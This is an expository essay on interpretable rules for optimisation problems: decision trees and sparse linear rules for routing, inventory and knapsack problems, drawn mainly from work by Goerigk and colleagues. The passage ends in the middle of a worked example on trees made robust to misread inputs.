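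Measuring simplicity by depth makes the tree seem simpler than it is. The same 21 lines in each direction create up to 484 cells, so the tree can have well over a thousand leaves. A person could carry out any single decision but could not take in the whole policy. The questions also compare weighted sums of the coordinates, which are harder to read than the single thresholds in the project tree. The guarantee is useful only when there are few dimensions, because it includes the term 2ᵈ, which is already 1,024 for d = 10.

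The proof also covers a robot that sometimes fails to move, provided the probability of failure is the same everywhere and for every move. These failures slow all routes by the same factor, so the shortest route stays the same. The proof does not cover a robot that sometimes slips sideways, and Mansour and colleagues leave open other kinds of noise and problems beyond mazes. Their paper's title is accurate for these mazes, but the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

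### Why these cases are hard to recognise

In both the shop and the maze, the best decision depends only on a short description of the current state, which is the stock level for the shop and the position for the robot. If customers won't wait, the shop's description must also include every outstanding order, and the simple rule is no longer optimal. The maze and the worst-case problems also have many equally good solutions, so at least one of them may be simple. Scarf's result doesn't depend on such ties, because the shape of the cost curve means that exceptions to the two-number rule would not lower the cost.

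A practitioner can seldom tell from the description of a problem whether it has these properties. The lecture notes on inventory control call them "quite fragile", and the assumptions that matter may look like details. In a real shop, some customers wait and others leave, and suppliers have limited capacity. Feinberg notes that limited capacity alone can make (s, S) policies suboptimal. Even experts needed years to settle the basic case. Researchers in the 1950s liked the idea of waiting until an order was worth its fixed cost but could not prove that it was optimal, and Zabel later corrected gaps in Scarf's proof.

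A simple rule may perform as well as a complex one even if nobody has proved that it does. Mansour and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether an interpretable policy could match the existing black boxes for Go or protein folding. The lecture notes suggest exactly solving a version of the problem with only a few periods and looking for a pattern, which may show what to try to prove.

It is often easier to limit how far a simple rule can be from optimal than to prove that it is optimal. Setting that limit requires a *lower bound*, a cost that no policy can beat. For the shop whose customers leave, Xin and Goldberg use the expected cost of a single day on which the shop can choose its stock freely and without delay. If that bound is 100 and an order-up-to rule costs 104 per day, the rule costs at most 4 per cent more than the optimal policy, even though that policy remains unknown.

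## Decision trees that prescribe complete solutions

Most organisations that want a rule their staff can follow have no theorem like Scarf's. They can still fix the form of the rule in advance, search for the best rule of that form and measure how much worse its solutions are than the solver's. Goerigk and Hartisch do this for decision trees in which every leaf holds one complete solution, such as a full list of projects or a route with every street. In October 2026 Goerigk and colleagues still listed small trees and sparse linear rules as the available interpretable surrogates.

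### From cost scenarios to leaves

The search starts from N training scenarios with costs c₁ to c_N. The modeller chooses Q, the number of questions the tree may have. Each question compares one cost with a threshold. As in the project tree, all branches use the same question at a given level, so a tree with Q questions has K = 2^Q leaves.

The search must find the Q questions and the K solutions in the leaves that give the lowest total cost over the training scenarios. This total treats all scenarios as equally likely. A cautious planner could instead minimise the highest cost in any scenario, or the variance in cost across scenarios. Whichever objective is used, the user must be able to observe the costs in the questions before acting. For example, a dispatcher can't use a tree that starts with a travel time if they learn the state of the roads only after the vans have left.

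### Choosing questions and solutions together

The shortcut of solving each scenario separately and then training an ordinary classification tree to predict the optimal solution has two drawbacks. In the example with five projects, the ten scenarios have seven different optimal pairs, but a tree with four leaves can hold only four. Training also penalises every wrong pair equally, whether it costs 1 or 10 more than the optimal pair.

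Goerigk and Hartisch therefore choose the questions and solutions together using an *integer program*, an optimisation model in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Yes-or-no variables record which cost each question uses and which leaf each scenario reaches. Other variables represent the thresholds and the K solutions. The constraints assign each scenario to the leaf that matches its answers and require every leaf to hold a feasible solution.

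The problem becomes much easier once the questions are fixed, because they determine which scenarios share a leaf and therefore a solution. The best solution for each leaf can then be found by adding up its scenarios' costs and solving one ordinary optimisation problem with the totals. For example, two of the ten scenarios reach the leaf where project 2 is cheap and project 3 is expensive. Their project costs are (7, 1, 7, 3, 7) and (8, 4, 7, 2, 3), which add up to (15, 5, 14, 5, 10). The cheapest pair is projects 2 and 4, at a total cost of 10.

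In the tree that Goerigk and Hartisch print, this leaf contains projects 2 and 5, which cost 15. Replacing them with projects 2 and 4 lowers the tree's total from 63 to 58 and raises its scaled score from 0.75 to 0.875, without changing either question. Half of the gap of 10 between the printed tree and the solver therefore comes from the wrong pair of projects in this leaf, not from making the solution interpretable.

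*Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (2020) derives the same calculation for trees in which each leaf predicts a list of costs and a solver then finds the best decision for that prediction. The paper proves that the average costs of the scenarios in a leaf are the best prediction for it, provided that only one decision is optimal for those averages. The average is the sum divided by the number of scenarios, so it leads to the same decision as the sum.

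The shortcut works less well for a planner who minimises the worst case. Each leaf then needs a solution that performs well in that leaf's worst scenario, and finding one is often much harder. For routes, Chassein, Dokka and Goerigk (2018), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty Sets for Data-Driven Robust Shortest Path Problems*, note that most versions of this problem are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

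### The greedy method

Thresholds that separate the scenarios in the same way are equivalent, so it is enough to try one between each pair of neighbouring costs. This leaves 30 questions for the five projects, and a computer can try all 435 pairs of questions. But a road network with 1,310 inputs and about 2,180 training scenarios has up to 2.9 million questions and about four trillion pairs.

The *greedy method* chooses one question at a time instead of considering pairs. It tries every possible first question, solves the two leaf problems for each and keeps the question with the lowest total cost. It then fixes that question and tries every possible second one. The running time grows in proportion to the number of scenarios, and any existing solver for the underlying problem can solve the leaf problems.

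The greedy method always finds the best tree with one question, but it can miss the best tree with two, because the best question on its own may not be the best first question once a second is added. In the five-project example, asking whether project 2 costs more than 5.5 and asking whether project 5 costs more than 4.5 tie for the lowest total, 75, so the greedy method has no basis for choosing between them. Adding the best second question lowers the total to 58 if the tree starts with project 2, but only to 63 if it starts with project 5.

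### Two sources of loss

Even the best tree can lose solution quality in two ways. The *shortlist loss* is the quality lost by having only K solutions instead of a fresh one for every scenario. The *sorting loss* is the further loss from having to choose among those K solutions by a readable rule made of a few simple questions.

To separate the two, Goerigk and Hartisch use a model that they call *min-sum-min*. It also selects K solutions, but it assigns each scenario to whichever of them is cheapest, without any rule. If x¹ to x^K are the selected solutions, it minimises the sum over all scenarios j of

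min(c_j·x¹, …, c_j·x^K).

On the training scenarios, the min-sum-min total found by an exact search is at least the solver's total and at most the best tree's. The shortlist loss is the amount by which it exceeds the solver's total, and the sorting loss is the amount by which the best tree's total exceeds it. *Min-Max-Min Robustness for Combinatorial Problems with Discrete Budgeted Uncertainty* (2019) studies a worst-case version of the same idea, in which a planner prepares K solutions and picks the best one after the costs become known.

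For the five projects, the best four pairs with free assignment cost 58, compared with 53 for the solver and 58 for the tree with the corrected leaf. The shortlist loss is therefore 5, and the sorting loss is zero because the tree's two questions happen to send every scenario to its cheapest pair of the four.

A sorting loss arises when the right choice depends on several costs at once. Suppose a driver can take street A or street B, and on four mornings A and B take (1, 2), (2, 1), (5, 6) and (6, 5) minutes. A driver who always takes the faster street needs 12 minutes in total, and one who always takes the same street needs 14. The best tree with one question needs 13, because it can test whether A takes more than 1.5 minutes, for instance, but not whether A takes longer than B. The shortlist loss is zero, because no other routes are needed, and the sorting loss is 1 minute.

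Goerigk and Hartisch describe an extension that would remove this loss by letting a question use a weighted sum of a few costs. One such question is "Is A slower than B?", which most drivers would probably find easier than a threshold of 1.5 minutes. In other cases a weighted sum would be harder to read. Asking different questions on different branches would also reduce the sorting loss, but users would have more questions to learn. Neither extension reduces the shortlist loss. Reducing that loss requires more leaves or a different kind of rule, such as the linear budget rules of Goerigk and colleagues, which can return a different answer for every instance.

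Free assignment is also somewhat interpretable, since a manager with four pairs of projects and every cost can add up the four totals and choose the lowest. But the tree requires only two costs and lets staff know in advance when to expect each pair, which free assignment does not.

### Tests on artificial grids

Goerigk and Hartisch first tested how much worse the greedy method's solutions were than the integer program's. They used grids of 5 × 5 nodes, on which a traveller moves only up or right from one corner to the opposite one, giving 70 possible routes. Each grid had five types of traffic, each with its own typical cost for every edge, between 10 and 30. To create a scenario, they picked a type at random and varied each edge's cost by up to 25 per cent. They built trees from 5 to 20 training scenarios and evaluated them on 1,000 test scenarios, using 100 grids for each number of training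 scenarios.

Goerigk and Hartisch calculated a scaled percentage score for each scenario and averaged the scores. With two leaves, the greedy method and the integer program had identical training scores, as expected. With four leaves, the greedy trees were about 5 percentage points worse in training. The difference was smaller on the test scenarios, where the greedy trees were sometimes slightly better. With 20 training scenarios, the integer program took around a hundred times as long as the greedy method, so they used only the greedy method from then on.

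Their second experiment measured the sorting loss by comparing greedy trees with min-sum-min on 900 grids of 10 × 10 nodes, each with 48,620 possible routes. They used 10 to 50 training scenarios. In training, four-leaf trees were 1 to 2 points behind free assignment. On the test scenarios, trees built from few training scenarios did noticeably worse. With more training data, two-leaf trees matched free assignment, while four-leaf trees stayed about 3 points behind.

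These differences are small, but they measure the sorting loss only roughly. Goerigk and Hartisch gave min-sum-min only as much computing time as the greedy method had needed. With two solutions, the trees even beat it in training, which is impossible if both searches are exact. With unlimited time, min-sum-min would have done at least as well as the trees in training, and the gap might have been wider. But the trees were built greedily, and the first experiment suggests that exact trees could have been a few points better. The true sorting loss in training could therefore be larger or smaller than 1 to 2 points.

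The artificial data also suit short rules. If an edge typically costs 12 in one type of traffic and 28 in another, its cost ranges from 9 to 15 in the first and from 21 to 35 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so a single question about that edge separates the two types without error. Goerigk and Hartisch acknowledge that they built exploitable structure into these scenarios and that real traffic may not have it.

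Trees of this kind can perform badly on new scenarios when they are trained on only a few. Goerigk and colleagues used them as a benchmark on 9 × 9 grids in 2024, and four-leaf trees scored 0.98 in training but only about 0.5 on test scenarios.

### Tests on Chicago traffic

The third experiment used real speeds from the City of Chicago's live traffic feed. Chassein and colleagues had recorded them every 15 minutes for 46 days in the spring of 2017, which gave 4,363 usable snapshots. They turned the street map into a network of 538 nodes and 1,308 edges. They interpolated missing readings and assigned a speed of 20 miles per hour to streets without any readings.

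Goerigk and Hartisch used half of the snapshots for training and half for testing. They drew 100 random trips and kept only those whose best fixed route had more than 50 edges. For each trip they built greedy trees with two and four leaves, once with questions about any edge, the day or the time, and once with questions about only the day and time. To save computing time, they skipped a random 95 per cent of the possible questions about edges.

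| Questions may use | Leaves | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel times, day and time | 2 | 14.0% | 12.1% |
| Travel times, day and time | 4 | 20.8% | 17.6% |
| Day and time only | 2 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Day and time only | 4 | 3.8% | 2.7% |

All of these scores are far below 100 per cent. Overfitting explains little of the gap, because the training scores are almost as low. Shortlist loss may explain much more. The benchmark is a solver that knows the travel time on every street and plans a new route for each snapshot, and four fixed routes may be too few to match it, however well a driver chooses among them. But Goerigk and Hartisch did not run min-sum-min on the Chicago data, so the results do not show how much of the gap is shortlist loss and how much is sorting loss. The skipped questions may also have lowered the scores.

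The rules based on day and time are also handicapped by a lack of information. A driver who knows only that it is 8 a.m. on a Tuesday cannot tell whether there has just been an accident, and neither could a black box with the same two inputs. A fairer comparison would be with the best unrestricted rule that uses only the day and the time. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the 2.7 per cent is due to keeping the rules readable.

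The questions that the greedy method chose help to explain the difference. When it could use all the information, 91 of the 100 trees with two leaves used a question about a street, 8 about the time and 1 about the day. Many of the streets were along the shore of Lake Michigan in the north-east, perhaps because their constant heavy traffic makes them a good indicator of conditions elsewhere. When the method could use only the day and time, most of its questions separated a few snapshots in the first or last hour of the day from the rest. Goerigk and Hartisch explain that speeds at a given moment are highly volatile, so a rule such as "before 7 a.m." works less well than people might expect.

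The better-scoring trees are harder to use. A driver needs a live reading from one street, which may be nowhere near the trip, and must then follow one of four routes with dozens of segments each. The tree shows which route to take, but not why the route follows those streets. Goerigk and Hartisch did not test their trees on drivers, and they recommend trials with decision makers to see which rules people accept.

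### How small the cost is

In their abstract, Goerigk and Hartisch conclude from tests on artificial and real data that interpretability may cause very little loss of solution quality. Their evidence is the comparison with min-sum-min on the 10 × 10 grids, where readable trees with enough training data were within about 3 points of free assignment. This comparison measures only the sorting loss on artificial data. It leaves out the shortlist loss, which is also a loss due to interpretability if the alternative is a solver that can return any solution. The Chicago experiment does not support the claim, because it has no comparison with free assignment and the trees closed less than a fifth of the gap to the solver on the test data.

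The Chicago experiment does not refute the claim either, because a tree can score low and still lose little time. Suppose the best fixed route for a trip always takes 31 minutes and the fastest route always takes 30. A tree that scores 17.6 per cent then loses about 49 seconds, or less than 3 per cent of the trip. If the fixed route takes 40 minutes instead, the same score means a loss of more than 8 minutes.

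Averaging the scores across snapshots makes them still harder to interpret. If the fixed route takes 30 minutes, the fastest takes 29.9 and the tree's route takes 31, the score for that snapshot is −1,000 per cent. This one-minute delay cancels out ten perfect scores, even if the tree saved ten minutes in each of those snapshots. Goerigk and Hartisch also do not explain how they handled snapshots in which the fixed route was already the fastest, which makes the score undefined. The paper does not report total travel times for the fixed routes, the trees and the solver, which would show how much time the drivers lose.

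## Rules that prescribe features of a solution

A tree with four leaves can hold only four complete solutions, and in the Chicago tests four fixed routes closed less than a fifth of the gap to the solver. More leaves might narrow the gap but would lengthen the rule. In 2024, Goerigk and colleagues proposed prescribing less in each leaf instead. Their rule names a few features the solution must have, such as the districts a route crosses, and leaves the rest to the user. They argue that this is also closer to how people give directions, since hardly anyone lists every road segment.

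### Meta-solutions

*Instance features* and *solution features* are easily understood properties of the input and the solution, such as the time of day and the list of districts, respectively. A *meta-solution* is the set of all solutions that share the prescribed solution features. The user follows the tree to a leaf using the instance features, then picks one solution that has the features prescribed there.

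To find a good rule, its designer must predict which solution the user will pick. Goerigk and colleagues assume that the user always picks the cheapest one. Let fⱼ be the instance features of training scenario j, X(fⱼ) its feasible solutions, c(fⱼ, x) the cost of solution x in that scenario, and φ(x) the solution features of x. The best rule a then solves

min over a of Σⱼ min { c(fⱼ, x) : x ∈ X(fⱼ) and φ(x) = a(fⱼ) }.

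The inner minimisation represents the user, who knows the current scenario and looks for the solution with the lowest objective value among those with the prescribed features. The outer minimisation represents the designer, who chooses a single rule for all scenarios.

The choice of features determines how much the user has to decide. If φ(x) lists every detail of x, the rule is a tree of complete solutions and leaves the user nothing to decide. If φ(x) is the same for every x, the rule prescribes nothing and the user must solve the whole problem.

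Loosening a rule cannot raise costs if the user always finds the lowest-cost solution the rule permits. When the complete solution in each leaf of a tree is replaced with its features, the user can still choose the old solution, because it has those features, and will switch to another only if it costs less. This holds for test scenarios as well as training scenarios.

### A budget for each category

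Goerigk and colleagues first apply the framework to the *knapsack problem*, in which someone must choose the most valuable set of projects that a fixed budget can pay for. The designer sorts the projects into F categories. A meta-solution then sets a budget for each category, and these budgets may not add up to more than the total. Within each category, the user buys the most valuable projects that fit. Goerigk and colleagues compare this to packing a bag with a rule that sets how many shirts, sweaters and jackets to take, but not which ones. The rule might set seven shirts, one sweater and one jacket for a week at the beach, and four shirts, three sweaters and two jackets for an autumn hiking trip.

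A small example shows what the user's choice is worth. A factory has a budget of 10 and three maintenance jobs that cost 5 each, while all its other projects are worth little. Today the three jobs are worth 4, 8 and 10. If a rule learned from past data requires jobs 1 and 2, the manager earns 12. If the rule only requires spending the whole budget on maintenance, a manager who sees today's values picks jobs 2 and 3 and earns 18. A manager who picks two jobs at random earns 12, 14 or 18, which is 14.7 on average.

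The random manager still beats the fixed rule today, but only because job 1 is worth unusually little today. Suppose on another day the jobs are worth 9, 8 and 4.

| | Today | Another day | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rule: jobs 1 and 2** | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| **Maintenance, best pair** | 18 | 17 | 35 |
| **Maintenance, random pair** | 14.7 | 14 | 28.7 |

Which rule is better depends on the manager who carries it out. Over both days, the looser rule earns 6 more than the fixed rule with a perfect manager and slightly less with a random one.

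Category budgets can also waste money. If the rule gives maintenance 7 of the 10 units, the manager can pay for only one job and cannot spend the remaining 2 units on other categories. More categories mean more leftovers, but less of each budget is left over when there are many small projects. This may be one reason the scores of these rules on test scenarios rose with the number of projects in the experiments.

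### A list of districts

For routes, a meta-solution is an ordered list of districts. Goerigk and colleagues divide Chicago into eleven districts. The driver must pass through every district on the list, in that order, and through no others, but can choose which streets to take.

An integer program for finding such lists uses one copy of the street network for each position in the list. A street within a district keeps the driver in the same copy, and a street that crosses a district boundary leads to the next copy. Assigning a district to each copy closes all the boundary streets that lead anywhere else. The program chooses the districts and the questions in the tree while finding the shortest route through the open streets for each training scenario.

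Goerigk and colleagues have to forbid routes that visit the same junction twice. Otherwise a driver told to go "red, blue, red" could make a short detour into the blue district, return to the starting point and then drive straight to the destination through the red one. The list would no longer usefully describe the route, even though the driver had followed it. In an example with two scenarios, the researchers show that allowing such loops changes which list is best.

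This condition makes the driver's task hard in principle. Goerigk and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any route without repeated junctions follows a given list. Their proof uses an unrealistic list that alternates between two districts until the route has visited every junction. Following a list of five neighbouring districts is much easier. The designer's task is also hard. Even in a network without loops, no fast method can guarantee a list within any fixed factor of the best one for several scenarios, unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly.

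A delivery company could use a similar rule to prescribe how many vehicles to send to each district, and a hospital could use one to prescribe how many nurses from each group to assign to each type of shift. Goerigk and colleagues suggest features like these for vehicle routing and staff scheduling, but they tested only knapsack and route problems.

### How to find the rule

The exact method extends the integer program for trees of complete solutions and chooses questions and meta-solutions together. With 16 projects, four categories, ten training scenarios and four leaves, the solver always found a feasible tree within 15 minutes but could not prove in that time that it had found the best one.

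A simpler method, which Goerigk and colleagues call the micro-to-macro heuristic, builds a tree of complete solutions and then replaces each solution with its features, as described above. The questions in the tree stay the same. The replacement is quick, so the method takes about as long as building the original tree.

Their *learning heuristic* avoids the large integer program:

1. Solve each of the N training scenarios separately and record the features of its optimal solution. This gives at most N candidate meta-solutions.
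2. For every candidate and every scenario, find the cheapest solution with the candidate's features. If there is none, set the cost to infinity.
3. Choose the K candidates with the lowest total cost, assuming that each scenario can use whichever of them is cheapest.
4. Label each scenario with its cheapest candidate, and train an ordinary classification tree to predict these labels from the instance features.

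The learning heuristic's weak point is its last step, because an ordinary classification tree penalises every mistake equally. Goerigk and colleagues give this as the reason its four-leaf trees did much worse than the other four-leaf trees on the knapsack training scenarios. On the test scenarios, however, the heuristic was highly competitive. When the researchers varied the number of categories, its two-leaf trees nearly always beat the exact method's four-leaf trees on new cases. The heuristic may overfit less because it can only use meta-solutions that were optimal in some scenario, whereas the exact method can tailor its budgets to all ten scenarios at once.

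The heuristic is also much faster, building knapsack trees from 200 training scenarios in under two seconds. Goerigk and colleagues recommend it for most large problems, and the exact method for small problems or when there is plenty of time. They add that computing time matters less than it seems, because an organisation builds the rule once and uses it many times.

### Results on grids

The route experiments used grids like those in the earlier work on complete solutions, and each scenario came from one of three types of traffic. A scaled score of 0 represented the best single complete route. Goerigk and colleagues averaged every result over 100 runs, with 100 test scenarios in each.

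A grid of 9 × 9 nodes has 12,870 possible routes. The table gives the test scores for one, nine and 81 districts of equal size.

| Districts | Leaves | Complete routes | Same tree, routes replaced by districts | Exact method | Learning heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
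| 81 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 81 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

With nine districts, the exact method's two-leaf tree scores 0.90, while the four-leaf tree of complete routes scores 0.52. The smaller tree is much better on new cases, at least when a computer works out the rest of the route.

The scores for one and 81 districts are almost fixed in advance. A single district covers the whole grid, so the rule allows every route and the simulated driver always finds the best one. The score of 1.00 therefore doesn't measure the quality of the tree. With 81 districts, each node is its own district, so a list of districts is a complete route. The new framework's advantage then shrinks to a few hundredths or disappears.

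With nine districts, most of the advantage comes from letting the driver choose the route. Replacing the routes in a two-leaf tree with district lists raises the score from 0.41 to 0.87 without changing the questions. Choosing the questions and lists more carefully adds only 0.03 or 0.04. A four-leaf tree is hardly better than a two-leaf tree, and the exact method's four-leaf tree is slightly worse.

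The number of routes helps to explain this. Each route on the 9 × 9 grid crosses five of the nine districts, and there are only six possible lists of districts. Each leaf specifies one of these lists, and the driver then chooses among 2,145 routes on average. On a 12 × 12 grid with nine districts, the driver chooses among more than 117,000 on average. On this larger grid, the exact method's trees still scored 0.90 with two leaves and 0.88 with four, while the trees of complete routes fell to 0.16 and 0.18.

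The benchmark was also weaker than it could have been. On the 9 × 9 grids, the search for four-leaf trees of complete routes reached its 15-minute time limit, so better trees may exist. When Goerigk and colleagues added training scenarios, these trees improved considerably on test scenarios, whereas most of the district trees improved only slightly. An organisation with years of traffic data might therefore see a smaller difference than that between 0.52 and 0.90.

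### Results with category budgets

The knapsack experiments gave similar results. Goerigk and colleagues drew project values from three base scenarios, set the budget to half the cost of all projects, and trained on ten scenarios in most tests. With 16 projects and two to six categories, the exact method's four-leaf trees had scaled scores about 48 per cent higher on average than four-leaf trees of complete solutions. With seven to 15 categories, the difference was about 26 per cent. These are percentages of the score, not of the value of the chosen projects.

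Goerigk and colleagues also tested a rule with no questions, which splits the budget the same way in every scenario. When there were many projects, this single split did much better on test scenarios than trees of complete solutions. On training scenarios with 140 or more projects, it was also at least as good as the two-leaf trees from the micro-to-macro heuristic. They conclude that the tree structure brought no benefit in those cases, where all the gain came from letting the user choose projects after seeing their values.

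### Results on Chicago's streets

Goerigk and colleagues studied a trip from the north-west to the south-east of Chicago. The real-world data mentioned in their abstract is the street network. They made up the traffic, defining four patterns for different weekdays and hours and generating ten training and 1,000 test scenarios from them. The trees could use only the day and the time. The 2024 version of their paper gives the following scores for trees with four leaves.

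| Tree | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete routes | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Same tree, routes replaced by districts | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Districts, exact method | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Districts, learning heuristic | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Districts, illustrative tree | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The replacement again accounts for most of the improvement. The first two rows have the same questions and original routes, but giving the driver freedom raises the test score from 0.33 to 0.84. The exact method clearly overfits. It fits the ten training scenarios almost perfectly but scores 0.30 lower on the test scenarios, because ten scenarios give little information about where four patterns begin and end in a week. The learning heuristic fits the training scenarios less closely and scores only 0.06 lower on the test scenarios.

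None of these methods produced the tree with the best test score. Goerigk and colleagues introduce it early in the paper to explain what a rule with districts looks like, and the results list no computing time for it. Its questions are more complex than those allowed in the other trees. They also designed the four traffic patterns, so they presumably wrote the tree with those patterns in mind. Its score of 0.87 shows how well a short rule can perform when its designer knows how the traffic arises. A planner with only ten past mornings to learn from probably would not find this tree.

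These scores also cannot be compared directly with the 2.7 per cent that trees based on day and time reached on real Chicago traffic. They come from a week of traffic that follows four designed patterns, on which even the tree of complete routes does much better, with 0.33 per cent. Nobody has published a test of district lists on the recorded Chicago speeds, so it is unclear how much of their advantage would remain.

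### Better and simpler at once

Goerigk and colleagues conclude that their framework narrows the gap between interpretable methods and black boxes, and that it can also make rules more interpretable because smaller trees are enough. Improving both quality and interpretability would count against the idea that interpretability requires giving up quality, but both conclusions need qualification.

The better performance is relative to an older interpretable method. Goerigk and colleagues state that none of their methods matched the solver, except in the trivial case of a single district or category. Requiring interpretability therefore still reduced solution quality, but by less than with the older method.

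It also shrank only in tests with a simulated, perfect user. For such a user, replacing complete solutions with their features cannot make a tree worse, so the tests could only measure how large the improvement was. The reported score for any given rule is an upper limit on what users who follow it could achieve, and real users may score well below that.

How far below depends on how much the rule leaves them to work out. With 16 projects in one category, a manager has to consider up to 65,536 combinations. With four categories of four projects, there are only 16 combinations in each category, or 64 in all, which a patient person could check by hand. The simulated user also knows the value of every project or the travel time on every street in the permitted districts. Few drivers know that much without a navigation app, and a driver who uses one is again relying on a black box to choose the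 streets. The dispatcher would still know in advance, from the rule, which districts the van will cross.

The claim of greater simplicity relies on counting leaves. By that measure, a rule with one district is ideal because it needs no questions and scores 1.00, but it gives the driver no guidance. Goerigk and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They write that the results, taken on their own, favour a single feature or very few, but that fewer features demand more of the user, and at some point real solutions may get worse. Neither the number of leaves nor the simulated score can show where that point lies.

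Goerigk and colleagues did not test whether people understand district lists better than complete routes, or whether drivers use their freedom well when a street closes. Their arguments for both advantages are plausible. Five districts, for example, are easier to remember than the 17 nodes of a route on the 9 × 9 grid.

They defend assuming a perfect user by arguing that a designer should choose features the user can work with. A user's ability to work with them depends on the person and the application, they write, so computational experiments could not take it into account. They recommend the framework for people who know the field and have the authority to make decisions, and complete solutions for everyone else. Goerigk and colleagues repeat the point in their October 2026 work on counterfactual explanations, writing that interpretable models must suit the abilities and needs of the people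 affected.

This is a reasonable limit on who should use the rules, but it does not explain why the tests include only one kind of user, since a computer can also simulate a careless user. Goerigk and colleagues propose two ways to do this in future work. A designer could assign a probability to each permitted solution and minimise the expected cost, or assume that the user picks the worst permitted solution and guard against that. In the formula above, the inner minimum would become an average or a maximum.

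Either change could alter which features are best to prescribe. In the maintenance example, "spend everything on maintenance" is the better rule for a perfect manager, while "do jobs 1 and 2" is slightly better for one who chooses at random. Rules should presumably contain more detail when users make more mistakes. Goerigk and colleagues also suggest building trees that allow for uncertain data, and *Towards Robust Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) addresses that problem for trees that prescribe complete solutions.

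### Sparse linear rules for budgets

A tree with four leaves can give only four different prescriptions, however much freedom each leaf allows. In August 2026, Goerigk and colleagues replaced the tree with a linear formula, which can give a different budget for every case. In the factory example, the rule b = 0.6f + 0.2 sets the share of the budget for maintenance, where f is the disruption rate, and leaves 0.8 − 0.6f for innovation. The formula prescribes a meta-solution, so the manager still has to choose the individual projects, including which machines to repair.

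With more than two categories, each category has its own formula. In symbols, the vector of budget shares is b = Af + c, where f lists the instance features, the matrix A holds the coefficients and c holds the constants. Goerigk and colleagues keep the formulas short by limiting the non-zero entries of A in one of three ways:

- *Row sparsity* allows at most K features in the formula for each category.
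- *Column sparsity* allows at most K features in all the formulas together.
- *Global sparsity* allows at most K non-zero coefficients in total.

These limits require different amounts of work from the user. With four categories and K = 2, row sparsity and column sparsity both allow eight coefficients, but under row sparsity the manager may have to look up eight different figures, two for each category, while under column sparsity the same two figures are enough for all four. Limiting the total number of coefficients to eight doesn't guarantee that each category uses at most two figures, or that all four use the same two.

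The exact method again uses an integer program that chooses the coefficients so that the best projects within the resulting budgets have the highest total value. The quick alternative first solves each training instance separately and records how the optimal solution divides the budget. It then fits formulas to these shares with the *Lasso*, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and so pushes many to zero, and removes further coefficients until the formulas meet the limit. Like the learning heuristic for trees, it is fitted to match the optimal answers, without accounting for how much a mismatch worsens the solution.

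A linear formula can produce impossible budgets for new cases. Suppose the formulas give the four categories shares of 0.7, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.1. Goerigk and colleagues set the negative share to zero and scale the rest so that they add up to one, which gives about 0.54, 0.38, 0 and 0.08. A person applying the rule by hand has to make the same correction. After the correction, a coefficient no longer shows the exact effect of its feature, because each category's final share also depends on the formulas for the other categories.

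### How the linear rules performed

Goerigk and colleagues ran the tests on 16 projects in four categories, with a budget that covered half of the projects' total cost. The possible inputs were the values and costs of single projects and figures for whole categories, such as the ratio of value to cost. They compared the formulas with decision trees of depth two from the learning heuristic, evaluated each rule on 100 test scenarios and averaged the results over 25 runs.

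With 24 coefficients, the exact method was nearly optimal in training but overfitted. This is unsurprising because the 24 coefficients and four constants amount to seven adjustable numbers per category, and the ten training scenarios give only ten optimal shares per category to fit. The search can also choose its inputs from a long list, so it can easily find some that match the ten scenarios by chance.

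Column sparsity made the exact method more robust to overfitting, probably because the search can pick only a few features and must use them for every category. Here, a limit that helps the reader may also improve results on new cases. The Lasso seemed to overfit less than the exact method in general, although its results were usually worse. It did noticeably worse under column sparsity because it removes single coefficients rather than whole features. The Lasso ran in a fraction of a second, while the exact method reached its one-hour limit in most cases.

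More training scenarios lowered the average value in training and raised it on new cases, as expected when a rule is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data. The trees and the column-sparse formulas from the exact method benefited most. Goerigk and colleagues conclude that sparse linear rules "can outperform decision trees", which is weaker than saying they usually do. The test design does not obviously favour formulas, because the data come from three base scenarios and a tree with four leaves can give each one a separate prescription.

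These experiments use a better baseline than the 2024 scores. Goerigk and colleagues compare the formulas with the best single split of the budget, used in every scenario. For both, they again assume that the user finds the best projects within each budget. The baseline therefore already includes the benefit of the user's freedom to choose projects, and any improvement on it comes from adjusting the split to the scenario. They did not ask managers whether they would rather work with a formula or a tree.

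## Decision trees built to withstand misread inputs

As the project tree showed, a small misreading near a threshold can send the user of a decision tree to the wrong leaf. In *Towards Robust Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization*, Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten look for trees that limit the harm from such errors. They assume that only the user's readings are wrong and the true costs stay the same, so a driver who mistakes a congested street for a clear one is still delayed by the traffic.

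### Two trees with the same cost

In the example, a driver can take path A, along streets 1 and 2, or path B, along streets 3 and 4. There are five past cases to learn from.

| Case | Street 1 | Street 2 | Street 3 | Street 4 | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 19 | 12 |
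| 5 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 4 |

The ordinary tree sends the driver along path B if street 1 costs more than 5, and along path A otherwise. This gives a cheapest path in every case, for a total cost of 36. If an adversary may falsify the readings by 5 in total, the most damaging choice is to lower the reading for street 1 in case 5 from 10 to 5. The driver then takes path A at a cost of 18 instead of 4, which raises the total to 50.

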